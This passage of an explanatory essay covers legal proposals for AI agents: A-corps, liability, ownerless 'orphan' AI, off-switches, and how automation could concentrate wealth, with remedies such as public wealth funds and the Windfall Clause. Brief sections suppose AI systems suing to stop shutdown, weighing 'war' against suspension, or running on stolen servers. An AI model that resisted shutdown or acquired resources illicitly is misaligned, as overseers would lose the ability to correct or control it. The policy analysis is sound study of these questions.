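The owners would have to identify themselves when they set up an A-corp, and a sale of the company would take effect only when the sale entered the public record. The credential an agent shows a supplier would identify the A-corp but would not have to include the owner's name. A company in Delaware's proposed trial would have to give its owner's name before every deal.

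Owners would have limited liability, with the usual exceptions. They would be liable for their own wrongdoing, and a court might pierce the veil if they had put in too little money. Arbel and colleagues argue that limited liability would encourage people to register, and that punishing owners for harm they couldn't have prevented would deter nobody. They would consider unlimited liability if experience showed that owners needed a stronger incentive.

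Suppose Ines puts $20,000 into an A-corp to sell her tea, and its agent causes $300,000 of damage. She loses her $20,000 and the victim doesn't recover the other $280,000, unless a judge decides the company had too little capital. Delaware's draft would require a minimum amount of capital. Arbel and colleagues expect trading partners to turn away A-corps that couldn't pay for the damage they might cause, but accident victims can't choose which company harms them.

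### Orphan AI

A registry is less useful when an AI system's owner has disappeared. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whom Brensing cites, call such a system an orphan AI. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes an automated newsletter that collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. If the record of its owner were lost, the newsletter could continue as before.

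One problem is that an untaxed business could undercut a taxed one. Suppose a newsletter costs $8 a month per subscriber to run and charges $10. An owner who pays 30% tax on the $2 profit keeps $1.40. An untaxed rival could charge $9.40 and make the same $1.40, so it would win customers without offering a better newsletter. Fagan discusses a warning from the economist Tyler Cowen that people might renounce ownership of an AI to enjoy its services tax-free. Cowen also suggests that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without human instructions.

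Fagan would use old property rules to find owners for such systems. Under accession, the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, so the owner of a cow also owns its calf. If investigators can trace the newsletter to its maker, the maker would own it, its earnings and any agents it created. This preserves the maker's incentive to invest and gives the tax authority somebody to bill. But if the newsletter owed more than it earned, the maker would have a reason to hide the connection.

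If nobody can trace the maker, Fagan would assign ownership according to where the AI runs. If it runs on a server that only one person or company uses, that party would own it, again by accession. If it runs in the cloud, on machines that a large provider rents to many customers, Fagan prefers first possession, the rule that lets a hunter keep a wild animal. The first party to gain decrypted access to the AI and take custody of it would own it. An owner would then have a reason to improve the AI and would owe tax on what it earned.

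First possession could also reward people for breaking into encrypted software whose owner only seemed to be gone. A public notice and a waiting period would reduce that risk, but they would also delay the capture of a harmful system.

Some orphans would cost more to capture than they are worth, so nobody would bother. Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty for capturing them. If an orphan was worth $10,000 and cost $30,000 to capture, the bounty would have to exceed $20,000. It would be worth paying if the system was costing the public more than that in lost tax and other harm, but it might also tempt people to release an AI and have a friend capture it.

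Liability is harder to assign than ownership. Suppose the newsletter falsely reports that a dentist has lost her licence. She can sue its maker over any carelessness in building or releasing it, but if she can't find the maker, she may have nobody to sue, because American law generally protects hosting companies from liability for what their customers publish.

Someone who captures an AI system and becomes its owner would be the obvious person to sue over its later mistakes, but it is less clear whether the new owner should also compensate people the system harmed before the capture. Nobody would want to capture a system with large debts if they had to pay them, but if they didn't, the capture would leave the earlier victims without compensation. The law could let those victims claim the money the system already had and let the new owner keep what it earned afterwards. To collect that money,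 somebody would need the key to the system's wallet, as Andy Ayrey had with Truth Terminal's.

Fagan wants every AI system to have an owner. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would let a sufficiently capable ownerless one keep its own earnings, which would make it the obvious party to tax and sue.

### Fortunes that nobody inherits

An AI system that could own property might become very rich, because it doesn't grow old and has no heirs to divide its fortune. At a return of 10% a year, $1 million becomes about $117 million in 50 years. The problem would be smaller with A-corps, because their human owners could take out the profits and would eventually leave their shares to somebody.

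Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who have lost their jobs, or to everyone. They add that taxes may discourage AI agents less than they discourage humans, who can choose leisure over work.

A tax would slow the growth of a fortune but wouldn't limit its size. If the government took 30% of the gains each year, $1 million would still become about $29 million in 50 years. Humans would keep the vote, but a rich A-corp could spend money on elections, a danger Hoel and Aguirre also see. Lawmakers would therefore have to restrict its political spending as well.

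### Switching off an AI that has rights

Others, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, object that an AI with rights could go to court to stop humans from shutting it down. This is less of a problem for A-corps because, as *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* points out, a state can dissolve any company it creates.

The agents would still exist without a company, but Arbel and colleagues argue that they would struggle to buy computing power because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. This is plausible if registration is compulsory and sellers obey the law, but the agents could still run on a stolen server.

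Most of *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* concerns AI systems that might one day qualify as natural persons, the legal category for humans. A state cannot dissolve a natural person. The paper distinguishes a kill-switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and saves its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and its current state. It argues that American law could allow a compulsory off-switch even for an AI with a right to continued existence. Governments already quarantine people and detain them before trial to protect the public, and those people keep their rights. The paper does not recommend building such systems and says no current model qualifies.

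The power to dissolve a company makes Salib and Goldstein's bargain harder to keep. The AI stays peaceful because it expects to go on trading, but it has little reason to expect that if officials can take away its company and property whenever they like. The state would have to limit itself to stated grounds and let a judge review each case, as it generally does with ordinary companies. The AI would accept a suspension more easily. If trade is worth 100 a year to it, it would lose about 8 in a month without trading, which is hardly enough to justify a war, provided it believes that humans will switch it back on. Such promises are less useful in an emergency, when officials may have to act before a judge can look at the evidence.

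### What an AI has to lose

All this assumes that losing money would change what an AI does. Arbel and colleagues argue that it would, because almost any goal takes resources, and an agent can't run at all without computing power. In their online simulation, readers can watch language models adjust their decisions as legal penalties change. But a model might react differently to a penalty after months on a real task.

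The threat also works only if the agent's goal outlasts the lawsuit. An agent told to sell as much as possible by December loses nothing if a court fines its company the following June. The owner can also weaken the threat. If Ines replaces whatever her A-corp pays in damages, the agent has as much to spend as before.

Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might pay their agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's money on the agents' own goals. An agent with such a budget would have a reason of its own to avoid fines, but its owner would be paying for goals the owner may not share. An agent with a $5,000 budget could lose no more than that, even if it caused millions of dollars of damage, so the judgment-proof problem would apply to the agent as well as to the company.

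Brensing's design would make the human-controlled holding company above each AI-run company ultimately liable. If the holding company had enough money, victims could collect even when the agent had almost no assets, and the humans in charge would have a reason to supervise the agent.

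## Who would own production that needs no human founders

Unless lawmakers let AI systems own property, nearly every company that an AI agent starts will belong to people, governments or other companies. The exceptions would be companies without shareholders. Many of today's largest fortunes came from founding a company. If agents founded companies instead, the wealth that founders now receive would go to somebody else.

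### Why founders get shares

Founders usually start with all the shares in their company, bought for almost nothing. Two friends might register a company with ten million shares and buy five million each for $50. The price is low because the company is worth nothing yet. Its value will come from their ideas and years of badly paid work, and they take the risk that it fails. Investors who join later pay far more per share, but they leave the founders a large stake because the company would be worth little without its founders. Investors often insist that founders who quit early give up some of their shares, so the shares are partly payment for work. Some founders, such as Base44's Maor Shlomo, never need outside investors.

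Under company law, shares go to the person who agrees to take them and gives the company something in return, such as money, property or work. The law doesn't reserve any for whoever had the idea. An AI agent can't hold shares, even if it supplies both the idea and the work.

### A company started by an agent

Suppose Nadia, a retired teacher, pays $200 a month for an AI agent and asks it to find her a business. The agent notices that small museums struggle with the customs and insurance paperwork for borrowed paintings. It writes software to handle the forms, finds three customers and prepares incorporation papers, which Nadia signs. She now owns all the shares in the company, though she knows nothing about museums. The model's developer has no claim on the shares, because developers' standard terms generally let customers keep what a model produces. The cloud provider gets only its usual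 fee.

The business then needs $500,000 of computing to serve museums everywhere. An investor, Viktor, offers the money for 60% of the company, and the cloud provider offers extra computing for another 15%, which would leave Nadia with 25%. A human founder who understood the business could demand a larger share, because Viktor would need her. But Viktor can ask his own copy of the agent to start a rival, so Nadia can't expect a much larger share than her own money would buy.

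Competition between such companies would lower prices, so much of the gain would go to the museums. The rest would go to whoever supplied something that rivals couldn't easily copy. That might be the cloud provider if computing is scarce, the developer if its model is much better than the others, or Viktor if few people can risk $500,000. A developer could also keep its best model to itself, use it to start thousands of companies, and own them all.

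### Why wealth might concentrate

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel call the rise of new founders a source of "wealth churn", because new fortunes keep the old ones from owning an ever larger share of the economy. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once the entrepreneurs are AI, a form of capital that people can buy and leave to their children.

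The essay takes its title from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital then needed workers to use it. Extra capital added little without extra workers, just as a third hammer adds little for somebody with two hands. So as the rich accumulated capital, each unit earned less and wages rose.

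Suppose a country's capital is worth 100 and earns 10% a year, so it brings in 10 a year. If the capital doubles and the return drops to 4%, capital income falls to 8 and workers get a larger share of what the country produces. If robots can use the new machines without workers, the return might drop only to 9%, and capital income rises to 18. The difference depends on how easily firms can replace workers with capital, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when wages rise 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 5% more capital per worker. Accumulating capital reduces capital's share of income when the elasticity is below 1 and increases it when the elasticity is above 1. Most estimates are well below 1, but Trammell and Patel expect full automation to push it above 1.

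Income would then depend on who owns capital, and few people own much. By Trammell and Patel's figures for 2023, the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% owned 39%, and the poorer half owned 1%. Housing makes up about half of that last group's wealth, and Trammell and Patel expect it to gain little from automation. Small investors also can't buy into most young companies before they are listed on a stock exchange. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

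Differences in saving would then add up over generations. Suppose two families each have $1 million that earns 10% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other spends 60% of its return, after 30 years the first will have about $17.4 million and the second about $3.2 million. Today the second family's children could still get rich by founding a company, but in a fully automated economy they could not catch up by working. Poor countries would have a similar problem, because much of their growth has come from combining foreign equipment with cheap labour.

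Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital that rises with wealth, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They admit it would be hard to enforce, because a robot factory that needs no workers can go almost anywhere.

### Economists' objections

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but not that it will approach 100%. A share near 100% would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or capital that grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on an additional machine stays high no matter how many already exist. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better models appear, and savers want a net return of at least 3%, each new machine must earn at least 33% of its price a year. A shortage of land or energy could push returns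 below that level.

This is a good argument against a labour share of zero, but Albrecht allows that capital's share might reach 70% or 80%. If it reached 75%, and people owned all capital as unequally as American households own stocks, the richest tenth would receive about 70% of national income from capital alone.

Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers for as long as wages matter. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a factory taxed at 50% has to earn 10% before tax. One that would earn 8% doesn't get built, and the people who would have worked there earn less. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving the factory abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

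Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth. Their case for it is strongest once wages hardly matter, while Albrecht is more concerned with the decades before that. A flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back to everyone equally, would discourage saving less than the tax they favor, but Trammell and Patel point out that company ownership would still become more concentrated.

### What workers receive now

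The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 53.0% for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 61.7% in the 1990s, and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020, according to S&P Global (2026). On a broader measure, Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that workers' income is below half of GDP for the first time since records began in 1929.

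These figures are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because most of the decline happened before AI agents could do much. James Knightley, chief international economist at the bank ING, told S&P Global that workers have been getting less of the rewards from growth for 25 years. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours worked rose by 0.2% and hourly pay by 1.0% after inflation. If companies no longer needed people, hours worked, hourly pay or both should eventually fall sharply while output grew.

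ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* (2026) points out that part of the income share workers lost went to the government rather than to companies.

### Losing influence while owning shares

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy even if they still received some of the income from it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere, and governments need people to pay taxes and staff their armies. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, so most production in the US is ultimately for households. If AI did the work and AI-run companies sold mainly to each other, these pressures would weaken.

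In a milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities, for example because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

Competition could leave people with little control over companies, even if they hold voting shares. If one company waits a day for its shareholders to approve a decision and its rival lets an AI agent decide in a second, the first company may lose the business. Its shareholders would then have good reason to stop requiring their approval.

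*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply, argues that this would not disempower everyone. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from production goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI systems invest for them. Unless those systems fail to serve their owners, power would probably concentrate in a small group of people. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that shareholders already usually get the profits despite having little idea what their companies are doing.

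The reply is convincing for people who own a lot of shares and control their own AI systems, but much less so for the half of American households that own 1% of the shares. Small shareholders would also depend more on the government than they do now. Somebody who loses their savings today can still work, but a person who lives on dividends would have no other way to support themselves if officials seized the shares or a court stopped protecting them.

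Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because many of them could do serious damage, for instance with engineered viruses. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting on their essay, replies that this threat would give governments a reason to want fewer free people.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. People who expect to lose their income and influence will probably organize, vote and protest before that happens. If so, they have a reason to demand a share of ownership early, because strikes work only while companies still need the workers.

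### OpenAI's public wealth fund

One way to give everyone a share is a publicly owned wealth fund, which holds shares or other assets and uses the returns for citizens. OpenAI proposed one for the United States in April 2026, in a policy paper introduced on its page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*, the fund would be nationally managed and would invest for the long term in AI companies and other businesses. AI companies would provide part of its starting money. The Decoder reports that the proceeds would go directly to citizens, and that in the paper OpenAI also supports higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

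OpenAI has something to gain from the plan. A national fund that bought shares in AI companies would raise the price of those shares, and voters who received part of the profits might oppose rules that reduced those profits.

Alaska and Norway both save resource revenue in large public funds. Alaska's constitution has required the state since 1976 to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Norway's fund received its first oil money in 1996 and now owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government spends about 3% of the fund's value each year through its ordinary budget and sends no cheques to individuals from the fund.

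Both governments had oil revenue to invest, so they could buy shares at the market price. A fund for the AI economy would need another source of money or shares.

### Getting the shares and voting them

A government could borrow to buy shares. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 4% and the shares returned 10%, the public would gain $60 billion a year, but taxpayers would bear the loss if the shares crashed.

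It could instead require companies to issue new shares to the fund. A company with 90 million shares could issue 10 million more, giving the fund 10% at no cash cost to the company. Existing shareholders would pay, because their stake would fall from 100% to 90%. In 1976 the Swedish economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that companies give a fifth of their profits, as new shares, to funds run mainly by trade unions. Business owners fought the plan. Sweden adopted a much weaker version in 1984 and abolished it in the early 1990s. In the current American debate, OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains* lists a 50% stock tax as Senator Bernie Sanders's alternative to OpenAI's fund.

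Governments can also ask for shares in return for help. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel by converting subsidies into shares.

A fund that bought only listed shares would miss the years when young companies grow fastest. To avoid this, a government could take 10% of every company at registration, when the shares cost almost nothing. Founders who planned to work for years would resent it, but Nadia would hardly notice. If an agent supplies the idea and the work, the levy has less human effort to discourage. Investors could still register the company in a country without a levy.

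Somebody then has to vote the shares. If ministers do it, the government regulates companies whose profits it also wants. Norway leaves the voting to a unit of its central bank, which publishes its votes. In the Intel deal, the American government promised to vote with the company's board on most matters, so it gained a claim on the profits but little control. Citizens could also tell the fund how to vote their part of the shares, though most would probably ask an AI system to decide for them. A fund that never votes can pay people, but it does nothing about the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

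The payments would be modest at first. If a $7 trillion fund earned 10% a year and paid out half of that, each of 340 million Americans would get about $1,000 a year. Paying everyone $20,000 a year at the same rate would take a $136 trillion fund, more than the American stock market is worth.

### How payouts shrink a fund's share

A fund can grow every year and still own less and less of the economy. Suppose it owns 10% of all capital, and all capital returns 10% a year. The fund pays out half its return, so it grows by 5% a year. Private owners reinvest everything and grow by 10%. The fund's share after t years is

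F(1 + a)^t ÷ [F(1 + a)^t + P(1 + b)^t]

where F and P are what the fund and the private owners start with, and a and b are their growth rates. If all capital is worth 100 at the start, the fund grows from 10 to about 43 in 30 years, while private capital grows from 90 to about 1,570. The fund then owns about 2.7%.

People's yearly payout still rises from 0.5 to about 2.2, but its share of all returns falls from 5% to 1.3%. Citizens who depend on it will therefore find it harder to compete for anything scarce, such as land in a popular city or political influence.

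The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only what it mentions:

| Assumption | Fund's share after 30 years |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2.7% |
| Private owners spend three-tenths of their return | 5.9% |
| All capital returns 4% | 5.8% |
| All capital returns 30% | 0.3% |
| The fund pays out nothing but earns only 8% | 6.0% |
| Private owners pay 5% of their returns into the fund | 10% |

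The fund's future share depends most on how much private owners save. If they also spent half their returns, the fund would keep its 10%. Today's rich save a lot but also spend, pay taxes and give money away, so the original example is close to a worst case. The fund's share also shrinks faster when returns are high, because the same payout rule then leaves a wider gap between the fund's growth rate and that of private wealth. Trammell and Patel expect returns to be much higher after full automation. If Albrecht is right that returns will fall as capital accumulates, the fund's share will shrink more slowly.

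A fund that earns the same return as private owners and receives no new money will see its share shrink if it pays out a larger part of its return than they spend of theirs. Norway aims to spend roughly its fund's expected return after inflation, which preserves the fund's purchasing power. Under the same rule, the fund in the example would pay out its whole 10% return, assuming no inflation, and its share would fall to 0.6% in 30 years.

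A fund could protect its share by paying out nothing for decades, but that wouldn't help people who had just lost their jobs. A steady supply of new capital would work better. In the example, a 5% levy on private returns would let the fund pay out half its return indefinitely and still own 10%. If citizens instead invested all their payments at 10%, they and the fund together would still own 10%, but people who need the money for rent can't do that.

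### Taxes, windfall pledges and shares for individuals

A tax on profits doesn't shrink in this way. In the example, the fund and a 5% tax on all returns would each bring in 0.5 a year at first. After 30 years, the tax would raise about 7.6 a year, while the fund would pay 2.2. The tax also raises money from companies that reinvest all their profits and pay no dividends. The American government already takes 21% of corporate profits, which is a little like owning a nonvoting 21% stake in every company.

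If a company shifts its profits to a country with lower taxes, the first country collects less tax, but a public fund that owns 10% of the company still has a claim to 10% of its profits. A legislature can repeal a tax with one vote, but it can also sell the fund's shares or cut its payouts. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money set aside for that year's dividend.

"The Windfall Clause", a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI developers commit in advance to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to world output. Suppose a developer promises 20% of its profits above 1% of world output, and world output is $120 trillion. The developer gives nothing on its first $1.2 trillion of profit in a year, so if it makes $1.7 trillion, it gives away $100 billion. Because the threshold is so high, the promise costs little today,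 and a company might agree to it.

The clause suits a future in which one or two developers earn nearly all the profits. If a hundred companies each made $50 billion in profit, none would owe anything, even though together they would make $5 trillion. A developer could also avoid payment by having its agents start separate companies and leaving the profits there, unless the clause counted all the companies' profits together.

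A government could also give shares directly to individuals. They could vote those shares, and they would be harder to dispossess than a single fund. The United States has taken a small step with accounts that give children born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 each to invest in shares. At a 7% annual return, that would grow to about $3,400 by age 18.

Giving people shares may not keep ownership widely spread, because they can sell them. Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in 1992, when high inflation had left many short of money. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group ended up owning much of the country's industry. In a fully automated economy, people who sold their shares could not earn enough to buy them back. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the law might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. Alaska's dividend already works somewhat like this,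 because residents can spend each payment but can't sell the fund.

Citizens of a country with no large AI companies would get nothing from an American fund. Their governments could buy foreign shares, as Norway does, but most don't have Norway's oil revenue. The Windfall Clause is the only one of these proposals meant to benefit humanity as a whole, and it depends on companies agreeing to it before they know how rich they will be.
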